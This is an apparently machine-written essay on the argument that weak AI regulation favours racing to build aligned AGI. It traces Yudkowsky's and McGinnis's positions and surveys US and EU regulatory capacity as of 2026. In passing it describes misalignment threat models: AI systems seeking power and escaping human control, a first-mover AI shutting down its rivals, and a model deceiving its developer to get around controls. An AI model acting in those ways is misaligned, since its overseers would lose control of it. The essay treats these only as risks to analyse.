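# The argument that weak regulation favours racing to build aligned AGI

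## The argument and its premises

The argument that weak regulation favours racing starts from the premise that governments cannot make every AI developer slow down, so somebody will build artificial general intelligence (AGI) whatever careful developers do. The conclusion is that careful developers should hurry to build an AGI that does what people intend before careless developers build one that does not.

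Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, made a version of the argument in the 2000s, and the law professor John McGinnis made one later. A more recent paper, *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023), considers a tax that would make harmful AGI unprofitable and a licence that would make releasing one a crime. Both measures work only on builders whom markets or regulators can reach. If some contender is beyond their reach, the paper concludes, the only way to guarantee a good outcome is to win the race oneself with a system that follows the will of humanity. Grace (2022), a critic of the idea, put it more bluntly in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, describing it as a proposal by people who fear a machine that will take over the world and destroy it to build another that will take over first without destroying it.

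### Terms

AGI here means an AI system that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people, though definitions vary. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, require it to perform most cognitive tasks at the level of the most competent humans, and reserve "superintelligence" for systems far beyond that. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, require it to be able to perform all cognitive tasks and to act alone over long periods towards complex goals. They add that the exact definition matters little to people who want to race. Such people care about a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead in technology large enough to let its owner dominate the world, and a system short of AGI might provide one.

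An AI system is aligned if it reliably pursues what its developers and users intend, and does not seek power against them. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) uses a chess analogy to explain why this may be hard to achieve. A grandmaster easily spots a novice's bad moves, but a novice can hardly judge a grandmaster's, and people checking a system smarter than themselves would be in the novice's position. Misalignment risk is the chance that an advanced AI system escapes human control with catastrophic results. In the usual account, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also give, a system has goals slightly at odds with ours. Power and resources help with almost any goal, so the system may learn to seek them, and if it is more capable than its makers, it may get them.

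Frontier developers, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, are companies or state projects that build the most capable AI systems of their time. Restraint means deliberately slowing or stopping the growth of AI capabilities for safety. Grace counts partial measures as restraint, including a general slowdown in research, a shift of people and money from riskier to less risky work, and a stop to one category of work until its safety is clear.

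Racing means speeding up development in order to reach AGI before others do, so a company that moves quickly for other reasons is not racing in this sense. For Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, a developer races when it makes its decisions mainly to get there first. This aim gives it reason to refuse any rule that would slow it down and to slow its competitors where it can.

### The six premises

Spelled out, the argument needs six claims:

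1. Somebody will build AGI soon unless something stops everybody.
2. Stopping everybody takes regulatory capacity: a government's ability to make rules for AI, see whether developers follow them, and enforce them in time. Governments lack it and will not gain it soon enough.
3. If only careful developers hold back, careless ones take their place.
4. A careful developer can align an AGI even at racing speed.
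5. Being first with an aligned AGI greatly improves the outcome.
6. Racing does not add more risk than being first removes.

Few people have defended all six in one place. Most of them turn up separately, in company documents and in the writing of critics.

The claim that AGI is coming soon rests mostly on forecasts. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts that put an even chance on AI outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047, and note that the estimated dates have since moved much closer. To illustrate how slowly governments act, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, likens political institutions in *Policy on the AI Exponential* to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree while an army cuts down the forest. The reasons Grace collected in conversation for not even trying to slow AI include two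 related ones, that regulators cannot understand a technology that does not exist yet, and that some of the countries whose cooperation would be needed are large, frightening and hard to talk to.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) states the third premise most clearly. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic gave this reason in February 2026 for dropping its promise to maintain certain safeguards regardless of what its rivals do. In *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how Anthropic wants its AI model to behave, Askell and Carlsmith call the company's existence a "calculated bet" of the same kind, reasoning that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better for developers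 focused on safety to be at the frontier. Grace reports a variant from the blogger Scott Alexander, in which public criticism of AI work most discourages the friendliest and most careful companies, and so helps the reckless ones.

The argument assumes that a developer in a hurry could still align its AGI. The usual reason given is that alignment research benefits from progress in AI. More capable systems give researchers something closer to the real problem to study, and may in time do much of the research themselves. If so, slowing AI down also slows alignment research, and speed reduces safety less than it seems to. The premise can hold even if a rushed AGI is less safe than an unhurried one, provided the careful developer still has a worthwhile chance of aligning it at speed.

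The fifth premise needs some account of what the first aligned AGI would do for everyone else. One account is that it would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, which the owner could use to prevent anyone from building a dangerous rival. Another is that an early lead would grow because AI can improve AI, whereas discoveries about safety would spread freely to everyone, including laggards. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a paper critical of racing, calls this the path dependence argument. A milder hope is that aligned systems would defend against careless or malicious ones.

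The last premise compares the risk that a race adds with the risk it removes. A race adds risk because it leaves less time for testing and may push rivals to hurry as well. It removes the danger from the AGI that a careless developer would otherwise have built first. The fourth premise concerns only the careful developer's own system, while the sixth covers everyone the race affects.

### Dropping a premise

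An example with invented numbers shows how much the argument depends on each of its last four premises. Two developers, Careful and Careless, can both build AGI, and no government can stop either. If Careful holds back, Careless builds it first, with a 60 per cent chance of catastrophe. If Careful races, it wins, with a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe. If Careful's AGI is aligned, nothing Careless builds afterwards can do serious harm. With all six premises in place, racing cuts the chance of catastrophe from 60 per cent to 40. The table changes one assumption at a time.

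| Premise dropped | What changes in the example | Risk if Careful holds back | Risk if Careful races |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 60% | 40% |
| Careless developers fill the gap (3) | Careless had been copying Careful's methods, so it slows down too and has time for safety work | 20% | 40% |
| Alignment is possible at racing speed (4) | In a hurry, Careful does no better than Careless would | 60% | 60% |
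| Being first greatly helps (5) | Careful's aligned AGI cannot keep Careless from releasing its own soon after | 60% | 76% |
| Racing adds less risk than it removes (6) | Careless speeds up in reply, wins half the time, and then carries a 90% risk | 60% | 65% |

The 76 per cent figure adds the 40 per cent risk from Careful's system to the risk from Careless's, which is 60 per cent of the remaining 60 if the two failures are independent. The 65 per cent figure is the average of 40 and 90. Careful has a reason to race only in the top row. The premises are not fully independent. If being first removes no danger, any danger that racing adds is too much, so if the fifth premise fails, the sixth tends to fail too.

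The first two premises instead rule out the option missing from the table, in which nobody builds AGI until somebody knows how to do it safely.

### Positions that resemble it

Other positions also favour speed, or at least a place near the front, and public debate often confuses them with this one. One way to distinguish them is to ask what someone who holds each position would do if every careless developer disappeared. Someone who accepts the six premises would slow down at once, because those developers were the only reason to hurry.

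If aligned AGI would cure diseases and make everybody richer, it is better to have those benefits sooner, whether or not rivals are also building it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list this among the common arguments for racing. Grace mentions a more personal form of it, in which a short delay is harmless for posterity but people alive now might die just before the benefits arrive.

Someone who races for profit or national power wants the advantage itself, so they would still have a reason to race against a perfectly careful rival. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, describes the AI industry as a handful of companies in an outright race for market share and investors' money. As examples of the national motive, Rendall and colleagues quote Donald Trump ("WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!") and a US congressional commission that in 2024 called for a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project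 to acquire AGI.

The national version comes closest to the six-premise argument in what *Mutually Assured Deregulation* calls the "Race-to-Safe-First Thesis". According to this thesis, democracies must reach AGI first to build good values into it before authoritarian states build in bad ones. But "safe" here means "in the right hands", because the danger is an AGI that obeys the wrong government. The argument from weak regulation is about the danger of an AGI that obeys nobody. Many people fear both, and it is not always clear which fear their case for racing depends on.

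A developer may also want to stay at the frontier without pushing it forward, which requires keeping close to the leaders but not winning the race. Anthropic stated this position in 2023. Its *Core views* held that some dangers might appear only in systems near human level, and that certain safety methods work only on large models, so a safety laboratory needs large models of its own. Anthropic also wrote that it generally did not publish its capabilities research, to avoid speeding up progress. It said it had kept the first version of Claude for safety research in 2022 and released the model once the gap to the public state of the art had narrowed.

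In its 2018 charter, OpenAI likewise thought that it had to be at the cutting edge to have any influence. It promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. Someone who accepts the six premises could gladly make that promise, because the premises make it important that an aligned AGI comes first, whoever builds it, but a company racing for profit could not. According to Euronews (2026), OpenAI dropped the promise in its new principles of April 2026.

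The hardest position to tell apart from racing is Anthropic's "race to the top". It means competition over safety, and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, denies outright that it means "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI". A company shows that careful practices are compatible with commercial success, publishes its safety methods, and relies on competition for talent and customers to get other companies to follow. The aim is to change how those companies behave, whereas a racer aims to finish before their behaviour matters. Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the firms they turned down which responsible practice had made them choose Anthropic, and says that after a few such messages those firms tend to take an interest in the practice.

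The distinction is less clear in practice. Amodei accepts that the race to the top works best for the leading company, and that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Yet two months earlier, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he had asked the industry to slow the growth of capabilities. Critics put less weight on the stated aim. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi Mowshowitz read an earlier essay of Amodei's as a commitment to racing because, he argued, Amodei said in it that others would go ahead regardless and ruled out doing much about it.

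### Holding back alone and holding back together

Unilateral restraint is restraint by one developer or country, whatever the others do. Collective restraint is restraint by several together, through agreement, law or enforcement. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes here for himself, draws this distinction in an essay on slowing AI and describes two forms of unilateral restraint. A developer can "burn a lead", which means using its lead over its nearest rival to work on safety. If it is six months ahead, it can do this for at most six months without falling behind. A developer can instead drop out of the race, accept that it will fall behind, and perhaps continue doing safety research that everyone can use, but the remaining racers would be as dangerous as before.

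Collective restraint can operate within a country or between countries. Carlsmith is comparatively hopeful about domestic restraint, because national governments already exist to solve problems of this sort. He finds international restraint much harder, because there is no world government, and one might itself be dangerous. Amodei's proposal of September 2026 uses both kinds. Under the proposal, Anthropic commits on its own to letting outside evaluators work inside the company. Companies in democratic countries then agree on limits to the speed of progress, with government support where the law requires it, and democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

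The second premise is that collective restraint will not come in time, and the third is that unilateral restraint does not help. Evidence for one is not evidence for the other, because a company that would achieve nothing by stopping alone might achieve a good deal by stopping along with its four main rivals. Even someone who gives up on agreement need not favour speed. Lifland (2026), writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the pause to negotiate with China. Lifland would resume development only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as the United States could manage without losing.

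## Plans one group can carry out and plans that need many

The argument that weak institutions favour speed depends on who has to cooperate for a plan to work. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, Yudkowsky (2008) divides strategies into three kinds by the cooperation they need. A unanimous strategy needs everyone, so it fails if a single country or laboratory refuses. A majoritarian strategy needs most, but not all, members of a large body, such as a legislature or the world's governments. A local strategy needs only enough talent, money and will in one place to finish a particular task.

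He thought majoritarian strategies sometimes work, but only for people who can spend decades building a movement. He also warned that history books record the few movements that succeeded and leave out the rest. Raising a hundred million dollars is hard too, but far easier than changing world politics. So local strategies are ordinarily the most plausible.

The racing argument's central step applies this classification to technology. Speeding up a desirable technology is local, because anyone who wants it can start work. Slowing down a dangerous one is majoritarian, because most of the people who could build it have to hold back. Stopping it tends to require unanimity, which Yudkowsky considered impossible. He advised people to ask which technologies they could realistically speed up or slow down, and in what order they would like them to arrive.

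He wanted to hasten "Friendly AI", his name for an AI that benefits people and goes on doing so however capable it becomes, rather than AI in general. He thought growth in computing power was harmful because it lowers the skill needed to build an AI without making it any easier to build a Friendly one. He also feared that too much money too early would fill his own field with pseudo-solutions. The chapter gives little support to a company that buys more chips to reach AGI sooner.

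### When one success is enough

A local strategy is enough only if one success makes further successes unnecessary. That depends on how much damage a single AI can do and on what a Friendly AI could do about the others. Yudkowsky described four cases.

| What AI systems can do | What people would have to do |
|---|---|
| The first AI cannot cause a global catastrophe by itself, and a majority of Friendly AIs can protect people from a few hostile ones | Majoritarian: get most developers to build Friendly AI, perhaps with the help of laws |
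| The first AI cannot cause a global catastrophe by itself, and one Friendly AI, working with human institutions, can fend off any number of hostile ones | Local and easy: build one Friendly AI |
| The first AI past some threshold can wipe out humanity if it is hostile, and can stop hostile AIs if it is Friendly | Local and hard: make the first AI Friendly |
| One AI can wipe out humanity in spite of the Friendly ones, and no AI can stop people from building more | Unanimous: make sure that nobody ever builds a hostile AI |

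The hard local case is a first-mover effect, his term for a situation in which the outcome depends mainly on which AI first passes some threshold of ability. In one illustration, an AI solves a problem in molecular biology three days before its rival, develops nanotechnology six hours before it, and uses the new tools to shut the rival down. The first AI to cross the threshold wins everything, however close the race. He cited humans as a precedent, since they got slightly ahead of chimpanzees and ended up with all the technology. He was glad to think the unanimous case unlikely, because he considered it hopeless, since given enough attempts a failure would eventually occur.

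Yudkowsky chose to prepare for a first-mover effect because he thought sudden jumps in machine intelligence were likely. He also reasoned that an AI designed to stay Friendly through a sudden jump should cope with slow growth, just as a bridge built for trucks will carry cars. If no jump came, people could switch to making most AIs Friendly, but a plan designed for slow growth would fail catastrophically if there were a jump.

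So the classification favours a local plan for AI if there is a first-mover effect, or at least if one Friendly AI is enough, and if alignment is within human ability. He was far from confident about the second condition. The hard local plan, he wrote, involves "a technical challenge of extreme difficulty". Somebody has to get Friendly AI right on the first try, before anyone else builds an AI to a lower standard. Engineers usually learn from failed prototypes, but if the first AI is powerful enough for one success to be sufficient, a failure would leave no chance to try again.

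The classification also does not show that local plans are more likely to succeed. The comparison with a hundred million dollars concerns the cost of starting, and a small group can start on a problem that it has no hope of solving. Yudkowsky allowed for this possibility. He wrote that if researchers found they could make no progress on Friendly AI, they would need to get out of that situation as fast as possible, because the danger would remain even if nobody could manage it. He did not say what the way out might be.

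### The case against bans in 2001

Yudkowsky had rejected the political alternatives well before he published the classification. His *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) is a book-length design for a Friendly AI that ends with a chapter on policy. His own organisation, the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published it. The chapter marks regulation and relinquishment with a minus sign and "selective support" with a plus.

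Bill Joy, the former chief technologist of Sun Microsystems, proposed relinquishment in his 2000 article *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*. He argued that people would be unable to control the machines they were about to build and should give up the technologies that led to them. Yudkowsky first objected to Joy's use of the word "we". He argued that if humanity were united enough to decide against AI, it could far more easily decide to end world hunger. At most, he thought, the United States and most other countries would adopt a ban. Computing power would keep growing, bringing AI within reach of the countries that had refused the ban, then smaller factions, and then a lone hacker in a basement. Before believing anyone who offered to stop that growth, he wanted to see a test case, such as every country giving up its nuclear weapons, which have few or no civilian uses.

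He also thought a failed ban would do harm by driving projects out of public view and giving the lead to states or groups less likely to care about safety. The second claim is the premise that careless developers fill the gap. To illustrate the mistake he saw in such proposals, he compared two plans. One has a 5 per cent chance of avoiding all danger and a 95 per cent chance of leading to a 90 per cent risk of extinction. The other has a 20 per cent risk. People may prefer the first, although its total risk is 85.5 per cent. This comparison depends on his assumption that a failed attempt raises the risk from 20 per cent to 90 per cent. If the risk stayed at 20 per cent after a failed attempt, making the attempt would lower the total risk to 19 per cent.

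He objected to regulation mostly because he thought regulators would not know what to require. He expected legislators to choose rules that sounded safe, such as unbreakable commands like those in Isaac Asimov's robot stories, which he considered unworkable. A court might check that a program had a required feature, but not whether the programmers understood its purpose. He compared this to a law requiring modular code, which programmers who did not understand the idea would follow by writing code that only looked modular. He thought a review board would do some good only if at least one leading project was even less competent than the board. He preferred to trust a process in which the smartest researchers end up with the most advanced projects.

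These are objections to rules about how to build a safe AI. They have little force against a limit on the computing power anyone may use, because an inspector can count chips without understanding the programs that run on them. Yudkowsky had to argue against such a limit on other grounds, namely that computing power was growing and that some countries would refuse to join.

Selective support meant choosing a preferred technology and trying to accelerate it. Even one supporter brings some benefit, whereas a campaign for a ban achieves nothing until it wins political power. Yudkowsky also had reason to expect this plan to succeed. In 2001 he predicted that making an AI Friendly would take less than a tenth of the programming effort needed to build the rest of it. A careful project would then lose little time to a careless one, and differences in funding or talent would matter more. He saw no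 benefit in waiting, because more computing power would make AI easier to build while leaving Friendliness as hard as before. The best time to build a Friendly AI was therefore soon after AI became feasible.

This is a direct argument for speed, and it depends on safety requiring little extra time or effort. He still wanted programmers to hold back an AI's self-improvement so that they could check it along the way, but he accepted that a shorter lead would leave them less time to do this.

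### McGinnis's legal version

McGinnis (2010), in *Accelerating AI*, used the argument to advise the United States government. He reasoned that relinquishment, whatever Joy meant by it, would have to become legal prohibitions, and that one could then ask who would obey them and who would check compliance.

McGinnis argued that if the United States gave up AI alone, it would only give rogue states more reason to develop it. A worldwide treaty would face the obstacles that had defeated nuclear disarmament, and he cited Iran and North Korea as recent evidence. Compliance with an AI ban would be harder to verify than compliance with a nuclear one. A bomb takes a few known technologies and a lot of infrastructure. "Strong" AI, by which he meant machines with the general human capacity for abstract thought and problem solving, might come by many routes, some still undiscovered, and researchers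 could work on it in a garage. A government would struggle to enforce a ban even within its own borders, because AI research has so many profitable uses.

Joy suggested that computer scientists and engineers take a kind of Hippocratic oath to refuse any work that might lead to AI capable of displacing humanity. McGinnis thought many would decline because they did not share Joy's fears. Governments that wanted AI for defence would not let their scientists keep the oath, and industry would pay well for breaking it. Even a sincere scientist could not be sure of keeping it, since nobody can tell which discoveries will advance AI in the long run.

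McGinnis proposed grants instead of a ban. Panels of computer and cognitive scientists, modelled on those that award medical research grants at the National Institutes of Health, would choose projects that advanced AI and came with suitable safeguards. The programme would start small and grow if it got results. He doubted that a prize would work, because nobody could define a friendly AI clearly enough to say who had won. He argued that if friendly AI kept a head start, people could use it to guard against the other kinds. He noted that Yudkowsky's institute also thought relinquishment infeasible but seemed to want the government to stay out, whereas he wanted public money to give friendly AI momentum.

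McGinnis was confident in this plan largely because he was optimistic about alignment. He argued that people who fear AI wrongly assume it must share the human drive for power, which evolution produced. He thought the likelier danger was indifference to human welfare, which was "much more easily cured" because programmers could make an AI weigh human values in its decisions. He deliberately did not explain in detail how they would do this. If it turns out to be difficult, his panels would be funding faster AI along with safeguards that do not work.

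McGinnis was asking the government to fund a technology that he said it could not regulate, which is consistent in one respect. A ban fails if even one developer evades it, but a grant programme needs only willing applicants, so it can fund good work without finding the developers a ban would miss. In Yudkowsky's terms, the ban is a unanimous strategy and the grants are a local one, with the state as the capable group.

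McGinnis is less consistent about what the government can know. He wrote that it lacks the knowledge to set clear requirements for a friendly AI project, and his panels of scientists are meant to supply that knowledge. But scientists who can tell whether a grant proposal has suitable safeguards could also advise a licensing authority. Expanding the programme once it had made progress towards friendly AI would also require somebody to measure that progress, even though he said nobody could yet define the goal.

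If a group with the resources of a college can build strong AI, public funding will not give friendly AI much of a head start. If funding does give it a head start, the leading projects will be large and expensive enough for a government to find. McGinnis could answer that grants would work mainly by making researchers care about safety, but that would make friendly AI more common without ensuring that a friendly AI came first.

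McGinnis also favoured public support because he expected AI to help governments make better decisions. It could sift growing masses of data, test policies in simulations and act as a "fire alarm" for the dangers of new technologies. His example was energy-hungry machines, which may have started to warm the planet when hardly anyone recognised the risk. AI well short of human ability would already be useful in this way, and he expected it to help with regulating AI itself. If he was right, regulators become more capable as AI improves, which is a reason to delay the most dangerous step until they have caught up. McGinnis saw no need for delay because he thought the danger was exaggerated.

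### How Yudkowsky came to seek a halt

In 2013, Yudkowsky still favoured a plan that one group could carry out. According to *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), a record kept by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, he said that civilisation did not seem to be handling the problem and that he did not expect this to change, so the mission was to "just go do it".

By 2025 Yudkowsky wanted the opposite. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares called for an international halt, under which nobody could keep more than eight of the most advanced AI chips without supervision. MIRI had also changed course. According to *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser* (2025), donors' money had once paid for alignment research and more recently for the book and a governance team. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by that team's Scher, Abecassis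 and colleagues, proposes a treaty that would stop dangerous advances but leave today's safe applications in use. The treaty would last only until developers could proceed without the risk of catastrophe, unlike Joy's relinquishment, which Yudkowsky had understood to mean that nobody would ever develop the technology.

Yudkowsky's view of alignment changed first. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a book review, quotes his post of 1 April 2022, ostensibly an April Fool's joke, which announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity" because humanity was obviously not going to solve the alignment problem, "or even try very hard". At that point he had plainly not gained any faith in collective action. MIRI (2026) now holds that if anyone builds a superhuman AI with present methods, the most likely outcome is catastrophe.

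If that is true of every developer, it hardly matters which of them wins. Yudkowsky drew this conclusion in a newspaper interview quoted in The Decoder's *If anyone builds it everyone dies researchers warn*. He thought OpenAI's management was noticeably worse than the rest of the industry, and some of Anthropic's employees noticeably better, but said this made no difference and the law should treat them all the same. In the invented example of Careful and Careless, he had moved from the top row to the row where Careful does no better than Careless because it is in a hurry.

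Yudkowsky's view of institutions seems to have changed later, and by less. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), he mentions one encouraging experience in passing. The people behind a proposed national ban on new data centres asked what he thought of it, and he told them that a superintelligence could kill them just as easily from a data centre in another country. They later added a rule against exporting AI chips to countries without similar restrictions. He was amazed, and remarked that politicians are in some cases "a lot more sensible" than the libertarian writing of his youth had led him to believe.

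He also draws a different lesson from nuclear weapons now. In 2001 he cited them as something humanity could not agree to give up. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* he cites them as an example of successful cooperation, because the United States and the Soviet Union worked together to limit their spread despite hating each other. Both points are true, since the great powers kept their own weapons while making it harder for others to get any. But a halt to AI would require more of the great powers than non-proliferation did, because they would have to stop too.

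Yudkowsky still uses this classification. He writes in the same essay that a ban on superintelligence would accomplish nothing unless it was effective everywhere. In 2008 he took that requirement as a sign that a plan was impossible, but he now thinks that a smaller number of governments could meet it. Under his proposal, states would gather the specialised chips that large AI systems need into a limited number of data centres under international supervision. The coalition would enforce the ban even on countries that had not agreed to it. If a country built a secret data centre, the great powers would demand that it shut the site down and, if diplomacy failed, would destroy the site with conventional weapons.

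The proposal depends on the fact that developers train the most capable AI systems on huge numbers of expensive chips, far more than a lone hacker could afford. Neither he in 2001 nor McGinnis in 2010 expected this. A coalition could try to control those chips, though whether inspectors could keep track of them is a separate question.

Over the same period Yudkowsky stopped trusting the people who lead the field. In 2001 he had expected competition to put the smartest and most careful researchers in front. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* he argues that the founders of AI companies and their investors "have been selected to be blind to difficulties", because anyone the difficulties could discourage would not be running such a company. If he is right, a developer's lead is not evidence that it is careful, and a plan to help the most careful developer win may fail because no developer is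 careful enough.

His loss of confidence in alignment explains why he stopped favouring the local plan. If he had become more hopeful about governments but still believed that safety was a small addition to the work of building an AI, he would have had little reason to want a halt, because a Friendly AI would have been within reach and he expected enormous benefits from it. If he had given up on alignment while still thinking as poorly of governments, he would have had no local plan left, and even a halt with poor odds would have looked better than a race that everyone loses. His kinder view of politicians and the dependence of AI on scarce chips help to explain why he thought a halt worth proposing in detail.

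Someone who thinks that current alignment methods are good enough, or soon will be, can accept everything Yudkowsky wrote about strategy in 2008 and still reject his later conclusion. Kraus regards the questions that conclusion depends on as unsettled, as the title of the review suggests.

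## What regulatory capacity is and how much of it governments have

Yudkowsky and McGinnis doubted governments for different reasons. Yudkowsky expected that legislators would not know what to require of an AI project, while McGinnis expected that inspectors would miss a project run from a garage. A government could fix either weakness and still have the other, so "governments cannot stop everybody" combines several claims.

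Regulatory capacity has five parts: legal authority, expertise and staff, access to information inside companies, power to enforce, and speed relative to AI progress. For example, to stop a company from training a model more capable than any before it, a government needs a law that lets it give the order, and staff who understand the technology well enough to write the order and judge whether the company has obeyed. Because the training happens on private computers, the government also needs a way to see inside the company. It needs a penalty that the company fears, or the means to shut the work down, and it has to manage all this before the training ends. Strength in one part rarely makes up for weakness in another, so a government that can impose huge fines still can't punish a breach that nobody detects.

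AI differs from older industries most in how much access regulators have to the product. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, points out that a regulator who wants to know how a car behaves can buy one, take it apart and apply published physics. Companies build the most advanced AI models in private and protect them with trade secrets and confidentiality agreements, and outside scientists cannot reproduce them. Governments therefore know mostly what the companies choose to disclose.

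In 2023, Hadfield and two colleagues proposed a national registry as a remedy. Developers would file a confidential description of each of their most advanced models, covering the computing power and data used to build it, the tests they had run and the risks they knew of. Business customers would have to check that a model was registered before buying its services, much as employers check that a worker has a permit. The government could quickly take a model off the market by suspending its registration. The United States registers cars, pesticides and medical devices but, Hadfield notes, has no similar system for AI.

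### Capacity and political will

Political will is the readiness of those in power to use the capacity they have. To outsiders, a government that cannot act looks much like one that does not want to, because neither acts. The difference matters to the argument for racing because political will can recover much faster than capacity.

The US government's will to regulate AI has changed quickly since 2023. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that in 2023 OpenAI openly called for licensing and governments held a summit on AI safety. The federal government later turned against regulation and opposed the states that attempted it. Then, in April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a "remarkable shift" among Trump administration officials who had spent months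 dismissing such risks. By early June the president had signed an order providing for government review of new models before release, 17 months after he abolished a similar review (PPC Land, *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*).

So the will to regulate returned about two months after a shock, but weakened under pressure within days. According to PPC Land, a draft order from late May gave the government 90 days to examine a model, but Trump put off signing it after industry objected, and the final order allowed 30 days.

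Capacity takes longer to build. The European Union proposed its AI Act in 2021 but could not enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models until August 2026, more than five years later. Lawmakers added most of those rules after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and enforcement powers still began three years and eight months after that release.

A developer who races on the assumption that governments will never act could be wrong within months if governments lack only the will to regulate. If they lack staff and laws, though, even a frightened government may act too late. Will and capacity are connected, because a legislature that does not care about a risk will not pay for inspectors, and officials without inspectors have a good excuse for leaving the risk alone. But a short period of strong will can produce lasting capacity if it leads to a statute, because repealing a statute takes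 another vote, whereas a president can withdraw an order in a day.

### The United States

Congress has passed no law regulating frontier models, so the binding American rules come from states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its main duties to developers that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and train models using more than a set amount of computing power. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days. They must also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of the risks from models they use internally. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar requirements but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The state's Department of Financial Services will oversee compliance.

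These laws mainly improve access. CSIS sees an emerging consensus on rules like these, which require companies to write and publish their own safety frameworks. Neither law requires companies to get permission before training or releasing a model. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, less than 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for any company required to publish a framework.

Much of the federal government's civilian AI expertise is in the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, which tests models by agreement with their developers. Congress set aside up to $10 million for it in 2024, when it was called the AI Safety Institute. A draft bill of June 2026, the Great American AI Act, would establish CAISI in law and give it $100 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2029, according to ArcaMax. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*,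 examines an OpenAI proposal for federal testing of new models and cautions that such tests can bind companies only as far as CAISI's staff and tools allow.

The draft met opposition for another reason, its proposed three-year ban on states regulating the development of AI models, which Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains. Bullock thought the draft was the best federal framework anyone had proposed but judged it harmful on balance because it would have overridden state laws.

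Meanwhile, the executive branch has acted without Congress. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) says the June order told a group led by the National Security Agency to design a framework for early access, in which officials can examine a new model for up to 30 days before its developer releases it. Participation is voluntary. The administration did not publish the framework, and *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports complaints that it is effectively licensing. Representative Lori Trahan told Nolan's magazine that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned".

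So the government already has some control over releases, even though no statute gives it that power. This control lasts only while companies go along with it, since a company that refused could argue in court that it had broken no law. It also covers release but not training, although a dangerous system might do harm inside the company that built it.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, though later White House statements name SpaceX instead of xAI. The companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), a government task force began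 work in October and told the companies to report incidents, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

The Accord at first had no deadlines. The task force and the companies agreed on some in December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

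The deadline for hiring auditors is three months after the signing of the Accord, which is faster than any American statute on AI has moved. But the companies can withdraw. Two weeks before the signing, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups told Senate leaders in a letter that voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow". They asked for mandatory independent audits and government-set safety standards. The administration was considering whether to make the Accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

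An auditor that a company can dismiss may still find faults the company wants to know about, and the government gains people who have seen how a frontier developer works. But such an auditor is least useful in the case that matters most here, when the audit gives a reason to stop and the company wants to continue.

### The three bills

Congress has shown that it can draft quickly. On 23 July 2026, seven weeks after the draft of the Great American AI Act appeared, Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced its part on frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes this as fast for Congress on any subject. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Trahan's office, says the July version would create a federal registry, require incident reports within 72 hours, and give a new Under Secretary of Commerce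 for AI Security 180 days for each of three sets of rules. Reportable incidents would include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls.

The House has had less success passing bills. Its committees approved 11 AI bills during the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

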